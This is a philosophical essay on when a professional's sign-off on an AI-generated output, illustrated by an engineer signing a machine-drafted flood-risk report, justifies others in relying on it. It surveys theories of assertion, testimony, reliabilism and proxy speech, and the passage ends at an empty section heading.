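# Human endorsement of AI outputs: when a person's sign-off justifies others in relying on them

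## The machine, the endorser and the person who relies

A person endorses an AI output by presenting it to others and accepting responsibility for it. The output may be a statement, a document, a calculation, a program or a proof. A doctor endorses a machine-written diagnosis by signing it, and a lawyer endorses a machine-written brief by filing it. People in offices usually call an endorsement a sign-off.

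An AI system produces the machine output. An endorser, who may be one person or an institution, endorses it. A relying person then believes or acts on the endorsed output without having checked it. One person can be both an endorser and a relying person. For example, an engineer who signs a report containing a rainfall table certified by a data company endorses the report and relies on the table.

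Law and custom required sign-offs long before AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) lists roles that rules reserve for a human, including the accountant who certifies financial statements, the judge who issues a ruling and the engineer who stamps structural plans. Even if AI does the underlying work in these roles, a person has to take responsibility for the decision and bear its consequences.

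### A flood-risk report

Suppose a developer wants to sell forty houses beside a river. An AI system drafts a flood-risk report from the developer's ground survey and the public river-gauge records. Its main finding is a 1 in 200 chance of floodwater entering the houses in any given year. A licensed engineer reads the draft, changes some wording and signs it. A buyer with no training in hydrology reads the finding, sees the signature and buys a house.

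The AI system had only the files it was given and what it had learned in training. If the survey missed a blocked drain under the road, nothing in the draft would show the omission. The engineer can walk the site, rerun the calculation in separate software, and ask the river authority for old flood marks, but usually cannot inspect how the system got from the files to the text. Some regulators therefore require the engineer to be able to do the work without the system. The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors require a licensee to verify the input data, to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and to be capable of reproducing the output independently of any AI program. Unlike the engineer, the buyer does not know whether any checking was done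 on this particular report.

The buyer can look up the engineer's licence and check that the report has the right address and a recent date. The buyer can also ask questions, but cannot judge the answers. Waiting does not help much either. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1 in 50 a year, four times the reported 1 in 200. If the years are independent, the houses would still stay dry through a 25-year mortgage with probability 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent, compared with about 88 percent at the reported rate. So 25 dry years would be only weak evidence that the report was right, and a flood in the third year would not prove it wrong.

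*The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on what professionals' promises to pay damages reveal about their skill, describes a client in the same position, who receives a load calculation that an AI produced and an engineer signed. The document is excellent, but the client cannot tell from it whether the engineer could still catch the AI's errors. Clumsy prose used to give readers some warning that an author was careless. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) concludes that when machines write as well as experts, a fluent report is evidence about the machine, not about whoever signed it.

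The closest published parallel to the flood report is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), a case from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. In it, an engineer uses AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans for the same site. The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory look. The board found the checking of the report adequate, though it faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and for leaving out citations. It held that sealing the plans with so little oversight was unethical. The client noticed that the report read as if two people had written it, and that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. But that client could read engineering drawings, while a house buyer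 might not be able to and would see the same seal on both documents.

### Assertion, testimony and justified reliance

The sentence "the annual chance of flooding is 1 in 200" means the same in the unsigned draft as in the signed report, but the signature changes what somebody is doing with it. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege and Charles Sanders Peirce have distinguished a claim's content from the act a speaker performs with it, since one can affirm, doubt, or ask about the same thing. To assert a claim is to put it forward as true and, according to one family of theories among several, to become answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* traces this view to Peirce, who held that a speaker becomes liable to a penalty if the claim is false and the speaker has no sufficient excuse. The entry compares asserting to signing a contract.

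Testimony is assertion that a speaker offers to others as a reason to believe what the speaker asserts. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as testimony any declarative sentence that a speaker asserts to a hearer or an audience. The engineer gives testimony by handing over the signed report. Whether the AI's draft could already have been testimony is disputed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that it could, because nobody can hold a machine to account for the worth of its outputs. They call this problem the "testimony gap" and conclude that machine outputs justify belief only where a person accepts responsibility for them.

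Reliance is justified when the person relying has adequate reason for it, whether or not the output proves true. The buyer may have had good reason to trust the report even if the kitchen later floods. Someone who trusts an anonymous web page without good reason is not justified, even if the page turns out to be right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two main views on when somebody's word is adequate reason for belief. Reductionists require the hearer to have positive grounds, not themselves based on testimony, for thinking the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say. On both views, the hearer loses the justification if she has an undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a reason to rely on something. A neighbour's photographs of water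 in the street would be a defeater because they count against the finding itself. News that the engineer signed sixty such reports in an afternoon would also be one, although it bears only on the worth of the signature. Defeaters can be misleading. If an optometrist warns a patient that eye drops will blur everything for three hours, the patient has reason to distrust what she sees, even if the drops have had no effect. A defeater can also be defeated, as when the photographs turn out to show a different village.

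Grounds are the evidence or reasoning that supports a claim, as distinct from anyone's responsibility for it. For the flood report, they include the gauge records, the survey and the calculation. Having no grounds for a claim is different from having grounds against it. Before the report arrives, for example, the buyer has no grounds for or against what it claims. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, build this distinction into a formal account of when an AI system may rely on a message. In their account, a body of information may support a claim, its negation, both or neither.

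Alglave and Cousot also separate the reliability of a claim from the justification for a step that uses it. In their example, an AI agent checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The check may still be true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. The same problem can arise with the flood report. If the developer lowers the ground floors by half a metre after the engineer has signed, the signature is still genuine and the calculation is still correct for the earlier plans, but they don't justify the buyer in relying on the report for the house as built.

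### What a person may endorse

The phrase "a human approved it" is unclear about what the human approved. In the simplest case, the human approves a single output, as when an engineer vouches for the contents of a particular report on a particular site. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body whose standards bind its members worldwide, has a rule for such cases. Surveyors must make a written decision about the reliability of any AI output that will materially affect their service, according to RICS's summary, *Key elements of the professional standard*.

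For high-volume outputs, RICS instead asks for randomised "dip samples", so the person signing off endorses a batch. Suppose an insurer orders 1,000 flood reports, and an engineer opens 20 at random, finds them sound and approves all 1,000. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 20 will miss all of them more than a third of the time. A much larger clean sample would support a claim about the error rate in the batch, but would give little support to a claim about the report on one particular house, which probably nobody opened.

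A person may also endorse a system's general reliability, which is what Sparrow and Flenady have in mind when they write of a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator vouching for a machine. This takes different work from reading reports. PEGNL, the engineering regulator of Newfoundland and Labrador, says in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that it involves testing the tool on problems with known answers, varying the inputs to see how much the results change, looking for the conditions under which it fails, and documenting all of it. For a flood-report system, that could mean running it on rivers whose floods are already on record. PEGNL concedes that full verification of this kind may not be practical for most tools built on large language models, because their users cannot inspect their internal logic. It therefore expects professionals to review the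 outputs independently before relying on them, so under this guideline approving the system does not replace approving the report.

Finally, the object may be a decision based on an output. A planning officer who permits the forty houses endorses the permission but may doubt the 1-in-200 figure, perhaps because the floors would stay above water even in a much worse flood. An engineer could equally stand by the figure and think that nobody should build there. The decision can be easy to overlook, as when a surveyor follows an AI recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault, and so decides not to investigate other parts. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), the full RICS standard, counts such a recommendation as having a material impact on the service.

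An outsider can easily confuse these objects of endorsement. A developer might advertise "AI flood reports approved by engineers" in a brochure even though the engineers tested the software once and never saw the report on the site in question.

### Signatures, buttons, bylines and certificates

An engineer's signature or seal is the most formal kind of endorsement, but its meaning is narrower than many clients would guess. According to NSPE's *Position Statement No. 10-0061*, a seal attests that the person in responsible charge, who directed and controlled the work, is professionally licensed. It identifies who answers for the document but doesn't show how carefully that person checked it. A signature can also mean either "I wrote this" or "I approve this". *ClawXiv* (2026), a proposal for an archive of joint human and AI research, treats a signature as approval when an AI wrote the substance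 and a person made only minor corrections. The signer then attests to having reviewed the work and released it in its current state.

An "approve" button can serve the same purpose. When a programmer clicks it on a machine-written change to a company's software, colleagues run the new code because of that click, and they know whom to ask when it breaks. Nobody relies in this way on a person who clicks "accept" on a website's cookie notice. The programmer's click counts as taking responsibility for the code because of the practice around the button.

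People and firms endorse an AI output when they publish it or send it out as their own, even without a formal sign-off. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes workers in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses who rarely treated AI outputs as ready to use when accuracy or reputation was at stake. The chief executive of an outdoor recreation company let AI generate drafts but insisted that someone check the facts before they went into the firm's work.

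An institution can also endorse a design by issuing a certificate. In engineering, this is often a type approval, a certification body's finding that a design meets its rules. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) anticipates type approval for designs generated by AI agents, and recommends that the human engineer who submits a design remain ultimately accountable for it. A certified design would then have two endorsers, the engineer and the certification body. Because their sign-offs may also carry different levels of assurance, a person relying on the design needs to know what each endorser committed to.

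### Evidence and answerability

The engineer's signature may give the buyer evidence that the report is right. It may also give the buyer someone who answers for the report if it is wrong. A signature can do the second without doing the first. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI drafts contain a serious error. One engineer signs every sound draft and catches 80 of the 100 bad ones. Of the 920 reports this engineer signs, 20 are wrong, about 2 percent. A second engineer signs all 1,000 unread, and 10 percent of those are wrong, the same as with no signature. The first engineer's signature is good evidence that a report is right and the second's is no evidence, but both engineers have put their names to the work, so a buyer can demand an explanation from either.

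There can also be evidence that an output is correct without anyone being accountable for the output. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if AI systems could check their own work perfectly, this would address correctness but not accountability. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), which presents AI agents that write engineering reports, argues that an engineer cannot delegate professional sign-off to the system, however accurate it becomes, because signing off carries personal legal and professional liability.

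Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, wants AI systems that pronounce on high-stakes public questions to produce a certificate, a checkable record of the grounds for the verdict. He separates providing these grounds, which gives people something to contest, from taking responsibility for the verdict, and holds that doing one does not accomplish the other. Professional rules mostly secure responsibility. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) states that engineers are personally responsible for work they certify and cannot delegate that responsibility to tools, and PEGNL bars its members from blaming software in disciplinary proceedings. Such rules establish who is responsible for the flood report, but they improve its accuracy only if they lead the engineer to check it.

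They may well do that, so the distinction is not clean in practice. A person who expects to answer for errors has a motive to look for them. *Insuring the Fallback* gives another reason: a firm whose staff can still catch the machine's mistakes expects to pay damages less often. Promising to pay therefore costs that firm less, so its willingness to promise is evidence of skill. That evidence is weak if the firm promises more than anyone could collect.

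Philosophers of testimony disagree over whether answerability by itself gives a reason to believe. On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something guarantees it, and this guarantee helps to justify the hearer's belief even though it is not evidence. The standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jennifer Lackey, involves an eavesdropper. Suppose the engineer addresses the flood report to the buyer and a neighbour happens to read a copy. The two know the same things about the engineer and the site, but only the buyer has received an assurance. It is hard to see why the buyer's belief should be any better justified than the neighbour's. If it is not, the assurance must be valuable in some other way, for instance through what the buyer may demand of the engineer afterwards. Who may sign, how carefully they must check and what they owe when the output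 is wrong depend on how evidence and answerability relate.

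## Whether a machine output needs a person behind it

A buyer who receives the flood report unsigned has a fluent document and a figure, but nobody answers for either. Sparrow and Flenady think such a document gives her no reason to believe what it says. Their argument for the testimony gap combines a claim about what asserting involves with one about what machines cannot do.

### How the argument runs

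The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something is an act, and that people are responsible for their acts. A speaker commits herself to whatever follows from her claim and must be ready to defend the claim with reasons. Somebody who says that an object is wholly copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Some claims also have consequences for what to do. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to get out. Brandom thinks the child has produced the sentence without grasping what it means.

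Not every philosopher accepts this starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative accounts of assertion, which treat norms as essential to it, from descriptive ones. Someone who thinks asserting is just expressing a belief does not need answerability to explain it. She might still deny that machines assert, because she thinks they have no beliefs, but she could not use Brandom's argument.

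Sparrow and Flenady claim that nobody can hold machines morally responsible, a view they regard as close to a consensus. They explain this by arguing that to hold someone responsible, people must be able to imagine that person feeling remorse, and to tell remorse from mere irritation at how things turned out. People tell the two apart by attending to faces and voices. If a machine looked like a filing cabinet, nobody could say what would count as its feeling remorse. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible agents.

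If asserting something requires answering for it, and machines cannot answer for anything, then machines do not assert and their outputs are not testimony. Sparrow and Flenady go further and hold that these outputs are worthless as evidence, and give nobody a reason for belief or action, unless a person vouches for the machine, which is their term for endorsing it or what it produces. A person who vouches turns the output into a claim that she may have to defend, and others may then be justified in relying on it.

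They see the same problem in the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics object to letting a machine decide whom to kill. It would be no better if the machine only printed lists of targets and soldiers attacked everyone on them as a matter of routine. The soldiers would be treating the list as a reason to shoot, although no person had judged that the people on it were legitimate targets.

### Brandom's parrot

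Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to reliably squawk "That is red" when it sees something red. A human observer who says the same words may be no more accurate than the parrot. Brandom uses the example to consider what a listener can do with the words.

A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things go together. The bird responds reliably to red things, as a photocell does to certain kinds of light. When a person says that the thing is red, Brandom thinks the listener can use the claim itself as a premise, and not only the fact that this speaker's words usually accompany red things. The listener can then infer that the thing is coloured and that it is not green, so it is not the unripe one.

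Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to a parrot's squawks. On their account, the outputs may match the facts but do not describe anything and have no conceptual content. An obvious reply is that a chatbot, unlike a parrot, can also report that red things are coloured and not green. They answer that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light and that nobody can hold it responsible for failing to. The point about stopping is weak, since driverless cars, which their opening paragraph mentions, do stop at red lights. Only the point about responsibility is left, so the claim that AI outputs have no content depends on the claim that machines cannot be held responsible for them, and cannot be used as independent support for it.

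Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend the rival position on content in *Making AI Intelligible*. Their example is Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The network learned by adjusting itself until its scores were close to those human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Cappelen and Dever think this history helps explain why the number is about creditworthiness. With other training data, the same starting network could have produced numbers about people's politics. If they are right, an AI system's "1 in 200" can be about flooding whether or not anyone signs it. The buyer would still need to know whether the figure is correct, because a meaningful figure can be badly wrong.

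### What vouching adds

One can accept everything Brandom says about the parrot and still doubt that outputs nobody has vouched for are worthless. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track some phenomenon, and form beliefs on that basis. They add that she is responsible for those beliefs, but she also has a reason for them, and the outputs are part of it. The claim that outputs "in themselves" give no reason can then only mean that they are useless to someone who knows nothing about the machine, as smoke is to someone who has never connected it with fire.

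Reductionists want independent grounds for trusting any speaker, so they initially treat a stranger's word and an AI output alike, and a good record can support either. The assurance view distinguishes human speech from AI output more sharply, because a machine cannot give a guarantee. The strong form of the testimony gap therefore depends heavily on the assurance view, which already faces the eavesdropper objection.

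Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, mention a child with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors but received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. They do not use the case to argue against the testimony gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that an output nobody has vouched for gives no reason for action. The mother surely had some reason to look into the suggestion before any doctor agreed with it. A reason to investigate is much weaker than a reason to operate, and a doctor's endorsement might well turn the first into the second.

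Vouching can add evidence when the voucher knows something that the relying person does not. This is hard to see with the parrot, because it has one squawk and one colour, and anyone could test it a hundred times in an afternoon. An AI system writes each report about a new site, so the buyer has to decide which earlier reports to compare hers with. Suppose detailed surveys later confirmed 950 of a system's last 1,000 flood reports. Fifty of those reports concerned sites with altered drainage, and the surveys confirmed only 30 of the 50. A buyer who knows only the overall record would put the chance that her report is sound at 95 percent. If the drain under the road at her site is blocked, 60 percent is a better estimate. An engineer who has walked the site knows which figure applies, and her signature can give the benefit of that knowledge to a buyer who has never thought about drains.

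If the engineer signs without looking, the signature reflects no such knowledge. One of the two engineers described earlier signed all 1,000 drafts unread, and his signature did not change the error rate. If vouching alone could turn a worthless output into a reason for belief, his signature would have done so. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that a voucher must normally have some way of telling whether the machine is working. That is sensible, but it means that much of the buyer's justification comes from the voucher's evidence. The voucher's commitment instead gives her a person she can question and hold to the claim.

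Evidence from the person vouching for an output matters most when outsiders have no record of the machine's performance to consult. Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), argues that readers have more evidence that a view is worth thinking about when an expert wrote the text than when a language model did. Philosophy has few agreed answers against which to score a machine, so a reader with limited time has to judge partly by who is asking for attention. Schwitzgebel is defending authorship rather than endorsement, but a philosopher who read fifty machine drafts and sent on only one would give her readers some of the same evidence.

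Sparrow and Flenady explain the apparent counterexamples by saying that someone has usually vouched for the machine already, so people who think they are relying on the machine are really relying on whoever vouched for it. This is often true. A buyer who trusts a river gauge is also trusting the agency that installed it and keeps it calibrated.

The reply fails for the first person to vouch for the machine. If she was responsible, she had a reason to think it worked, and that reason could not have come from anyone else's vouching. Sparrow and Flenady concede that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have seen the machine work reliably over time. In that case, comparing the outputs with the facts gave her that reason before anyone had vouched for them. By vouching, she passes the reason on to people who could not have made the comparison, and she agrees to answer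 for it.

Many of the people who wrote a language model's training text vouched for their claims by asserting them, but this does little to support the model's output unless corrections to those claims also survive training. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a testifier. The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from, or what evidence counted against it. A hydrologist's sentence about one river may therefore influence a model's report about another river, but without the warning she attached to it.

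### Reliability without responsibility

Computational reliabilism makes the machine's record the main thing. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, whose steps are too many for any human to check, and Durán later extended it to some forms of machine learning. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, set out the central idea: a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. On the older theory behind it, process reliabilism, the believer need not know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect her to be able to give reasons for thinking so. They list four sources of such reasons:

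- verification and validation, such as tests on recorded floods
- robustness analysis, for instance checking whether a small change in the gauge data swings the result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

These sources lie largely outside the system's inner workings, so they remain available even when nobody can explain how a particular output came about.

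Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but think that Durán and Formanek attributed reliability to the wrong thing, because beliefs come from a machine together with a person reading its results. In their example, a robot helps emergency workers explore places where there may be a dirty bomb, and its screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice concludes that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits is likely to be more cautious. The same label can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable process for another. A validated flood system is also part of an unreliable process if buyers read "1 in 200" as a guarantee of two hundred years without a flood.

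Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how accurate a process must be to count as reliable depends on the moral stakes. An accuracy of 95 percent might be plenty for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for deciding whether to open a door in a suspected bomb laboratory. Because most users cannot assess any of this alone, Schmidt and Blatt give certification a central place and expect institutions to divide up the work of assessment.

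People thus have a role in this account too, but it differs from that of Sparrow and Flenady's voucher. A certifier finds out how reliable a system is and tells others. Suppose a certifier publishes sound test results for the flood system and then goes out of business. As far as evidence goes, the results would still seem to justify relying on the system within the range the tests covered, even though nobody would be left to answer for them. This counts against making justification depend on a continuing commitment. However, computational reliabilism cannot provide anyone who owes the buyer an explanation if her kitchen floods.

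### A new kind of testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, objects that philosophers have built their theories of testimony around human beings. These theories generally require a testifier to have intentions, to be assessable as a responsible agent, and to be something people can properly trust rather than merely rely on. AI systems meet none of these requirements, yet people form beliefs from their outputs. For example, a driver who hears from the navigation system that a road is closed comes to believe it.

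Freiman's solution is a separate concept, "AI-testimony". An output counts as AI-testimony if it states a proposition or allows the hearer to infer one, an AI system generated it with no other human directly involved, and the hearer experiences it much as she would a person's words. A recorded message on a defibrillator does not count, because the words were recorded in advance. If a phone reads out a text from someone's brother, the testimony is the brother's. A virtual assistant that composes a sentence about vaccine doses from World Health Organization data does produce AI-testimony.

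This fits ordinary experience better than the parrot comparison does, since people read AI outputs as sentences and argue with them. But it doesn't adequately explain when to believe them. On Freiman's full definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if those conditions hold and the proposition is true. As worded, this would count a lucky guess as a source of knowledge. If a system made up "1 in 200" without consulting the gauge records, the buyer would still gain knowledge, provided the figure happened to be right. Adding a reliability condition would fix the problem, but then reliability would justify the belief, and the new category would add little more than a name.

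Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, also doubts that new or revised concepts do much to answer the important questions, such as when to rely on an AI system. Bell instead proposes modelling the system as if it were a human testifier, roughly as scientists reason from an analogy, and keeping track of where the likeness holds. The flood system resembles an expert in having a record that somebody could examine, which may be enough for a question about accuracy. But it has no licence to lose, and that difference is decisive for a question about redress.

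Freiman still traces trust and responsibility back to the humans and institutions behind the technology. Because so many people contribute to a modern AI system, it can be very hard to say who is responsible for a particular falsehood, and Freiman leaves that problem for later work.

### Whether a machine could assert

Another way to close the testimony gap would be to build a machine that can assert. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. The machine's outputs must have a descriptive function, roughly that of being true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs need only be likely continuations. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs this function, but Butlin and Viebahn judge that agents still cannot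 impose sanctions on the model.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report that sanctioning a speaker requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn test these conditions on an imaginary thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a bad reading. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but nothing is bad for a thermometer, so it seems wrong to say that anyone has sanctioned it. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, for losing credibility to be bad for it. They saw little reason to think that the language models of the time met either requirement.

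For the buyer, this is a strange place to draw the line. A speaker's fear of losing credibility matters to hearers in large part because it makes speakers careful and honest. Álvarez and Espinosa, drawing on the philosopher Paul Faulkner, trace much of the value of testimony to this kind of social pressure. But the thermometer becomes more accurate after complaints without feeling any such pressure. If correction improves an AI system in the same way, the buyer gets the accuracy without the assertion. She does lose answerability, since there is no speaker who wrongs her by being careless, but she loses no evidence.

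Williams and Bayne think that a system can do something between asserting and not asserting. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today is not quite asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is doing more than making a noise. They call this "proto-assertion" and think that chatbots do something comparable. Chatbots can defend a statement against a challenge, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported. There is also some evidence from inside the models. Researchers studying LLaMA, a family of language models, found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. They could make the models treat false statements as true by shifting the activity along those patterns.

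Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who defend a proxy account of machine speech, reply that asserting and promising do not come in degrees. If they do come in degrees, the testimony gap is harder to state, because a sharp line between worthless and usable outputs would have to rest on an activity with no sharp boundary. Either way, the flood buyer gains little, since she cannot hold a chatbot to account even if it half-asserts a figure.

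*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who rely on AI outputs to form beliefs and make decisions have already granted those outputs epistemic standing, and that people who treat the outputs as assertions cannot exempt whichever subjects they please. The point about consistency is fair, but people also adjust their trust in a thermometer according to its record without agreeing that it testifies. Reliance on AI outputs shows that people treat them as evidence of some kind, which both computational reliabilists and Sparrow and Flenady's observer accept.

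### Speaking for someone else

The most popular compromise is that a machine speaks as a proxy. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013 in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, arguing that law or convention can settle who is responsible for what a machine produces. He gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The girl makes the request, but the father is responsible for it. Williams and Bayne discuss a similar case from Green and Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, so the fines are the department's acts.

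This fits well with the testimony gap. A principal, the person or body the proxy speaks for, has in effect vouched for the outputs in advance. This also explains how someone can be answerable for a sentence no human has read.

It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. Williams and Bayne object that a typical conversation with one has no clear principal. The father wanted flour and the police department wanted to fine speeding drivers, but nobody at an AI company wanted to tell this user that her river floods once in 200 years. The company did not compose the sentence and has no opinion about the river. Green and Michel name the engineers who built the system as principals, but the engineers would then have to answer for millions of sentences they never saw. Sparrow and Flenady warn about this kind of injustice, in which people have to answer for claims they did not, and perhaps could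 not, endorse.

Williams and Bayne report a further difficulty raised by Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit. A spokesperson with some freedom to interpret makes her own assertions about what her principal believes, and others can sanction her for getting these wrong. If a chatbot is a conduit, it is hard to identify the script. If it is more like a spokesperson, it needs the same abilities that assertion requires, and it was already doubtful that machines have them. Arora, another defender of the proxy view, accepts that on his account talking clocks and thermometers are proxies too. Williams and Bayne think this notion of a proxy is too thin to explain what is different about chatbots.

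When someone acts through a human proxy, the two can share responsibility. Garcia-Godinez treats principal and proxy as contributors to a joint act, as when a landlord sells through an estate agent, and asks what each is responsible for. If the proxy is an AI, only the principal can be responsible.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that the proxy view fails even when there is an obvious company behind the machine. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning from its owner at home. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, as the proxy view predicts. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be out of place to blame Amazon, because the manual warned that Alexa would make mistakes while it learned, and no engineer chose the sentence or could have predicted it. Speakers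 normally owe the truth to the people they address, but in this case nobody owed it to the owner. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

He thinks people must either broaden their notion of responsibility to include some chatbots or say that chatbots do not really speak, which would leave them with no words for what chatbots do. He prefers to broaden the notion. His cases show that a company can be responsible for a product without being responsible for each sentence it produces, but they give less support to the idea that the chatbot is responsible. A warning in the manual may excuse Amazon, but that does not make Alexa responsible. It is simpler to conclude that nobody vouched for the sentence about the weather, and that the user should treat it as she would a reading from a new instrument.

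People could also keep the conversational language and treat it as make-believe. Williams and Bayne describe Fintan Mallory's fictionalist account, on which a chatbot is a prop in a game, like a cardboard box that children use as a fire engine. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* points out that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world, which is a limitation for anyone who wants information.

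### The unsigned flood report

Suppose the engineer never signs, and the buyer receives only the AI system's draft. According to Sparrow and Flenady, the draft by itself gives her no reason to think that the annual chance of flooding is 1 in 200. If someone in a position to vouch for the system in general has done so, the buyer may have some justification through them. If she has studied the system's record herself, she may form a belief, but then she alone answers for it. She cannot defend it to her mortgage lender just by citing the AI.

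A computational reliabilist would ask what she knows about the system's record. If she has seen published tests on similar rivers and can read a probability correctly, she could be justified in relying on the system without anyone's signature. This also depends on the stakes, since the same tests might justify her in choosing which of six houses to visit but not in spending her savings on one of them. Most house buyers have only the document. On the classical form of reliabilism, such a buyer could still know the risk if the system is reliable, even if she could not say why she trusts it. On Schmidt and Blatt's version, she would normally need a certificate from someone who has tested the system.

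On Freiman's account, the reader could gain knowledge from the draft as AI-testimony if the figure is true. Responsibility would lie with the people behind the system, but the account would not tell her which of them to contact. For Butlin and Viebahn, a system tuned for correctness may have produced an informative description, but it has not asserted anything to her if nobody can impose sanctions on it. She could still use the figure as she would an instrument reading, if she had reason to think the instrument accurate. She would be in much the same position if the output were a half-assertion of the kind Williams and Bayne describe.

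On the proxy view, whether she can hold anyone to the figure depends on how the draft reached her. If the developer commissioned it and gives it to buyers as the firm's account of the site, the developer has asserted the figure through the system, and she can hold the firm to it even though no engineer signed. The developer does, however, have an interest in presenting the site favourably, because it has forty houses to sell. If she got the same text by typing the address into a general-purpose chatbot, there is no clear principal, and she has nobody to hold to the figure.

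## What the endorser takes on

By signing the flood report, the engineer makes its finding his own claim. Brandom, whose theory of assertion the testimony gap rests on, says people keep score of each speaker's commitments and entitlements. Commitments are the claims a speaker must answer for, and entitlements are the claims a speaker has the standing to make. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. An engineer who signs a report unread is as committed to its figure as one who spent a week checking it, but he isn't entitled to it.

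### Keeping score on the flood report

The engineer signed a finding that floodwater has a 1 in 200 chance of entering the houses each year. He is now committed to whatever follows from that finding, including claims that are not in the report. For example, if the years are independent, a house that stands for a century has about a 39 percent chance of flooding at least once. If this alarms a buyer, the engineer cannot answer her by saying that the figure is not in the report. Brandom also treats actions as commitments. If the engineer signed the report and then warned his sister that the houses were bound to flood, the buyer could fairly doubt that he meant what he signed.

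People who write their own sentences usually have some idea of what follows from them, but someone who approves a machine's sentences may not. If an AI system writes that the drain under a road is "adequate", the engineer who approves that sentence is committed to a drain capacity that perhaps nobody calculated.

Signing a claim also obliges the endorser not to contradict it. On Brandom's account, as Sparrow and Flenady explain it, people can make incompatible claims but are wrong to do so. Suppose the main text of the flood report gives the houses a 1 in 200 chance of flooding in any year, but a table in an appendix puts their ground floors below a level the river has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching. If there is no wall between the river and the houses, both figures can't be right. An engineer who signs the whole report is committed to both, but he isn't entitled to either until he finds the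 mistake.

If someone challenges the finding, the engineer has to defend it. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) quotes Brandom's view that in asserting something one "commits oneself to being able to vindicate the original claim". Hinchman adds that the standards are not very high in everyday life. A friend who gives the time need only mention a watch. The engineer has to say considerably more, such as which gauge records went into the calculation, how many years they cover, and what he did about the drain.

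In return, other people may use the claim. The buyer can repeat the figure to her mortgage lender, and if the lender asks how she knows, she can refer them to the engineer. Philosophers call this passing the buck. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* describes a man who believes that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library because his friend Frost told him so. If somebody questions this, he can refer them to Frost instead of searching the shelves himself. If Frost heard it from someone else, he can refer the question to that person. In the same way, the engineer can refer questions about river levels to the authority that measured them. He cannot refer anyone to the AI system for the parts it wrote, because the system has not undertaken to answer for them.

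### "The AI said so"

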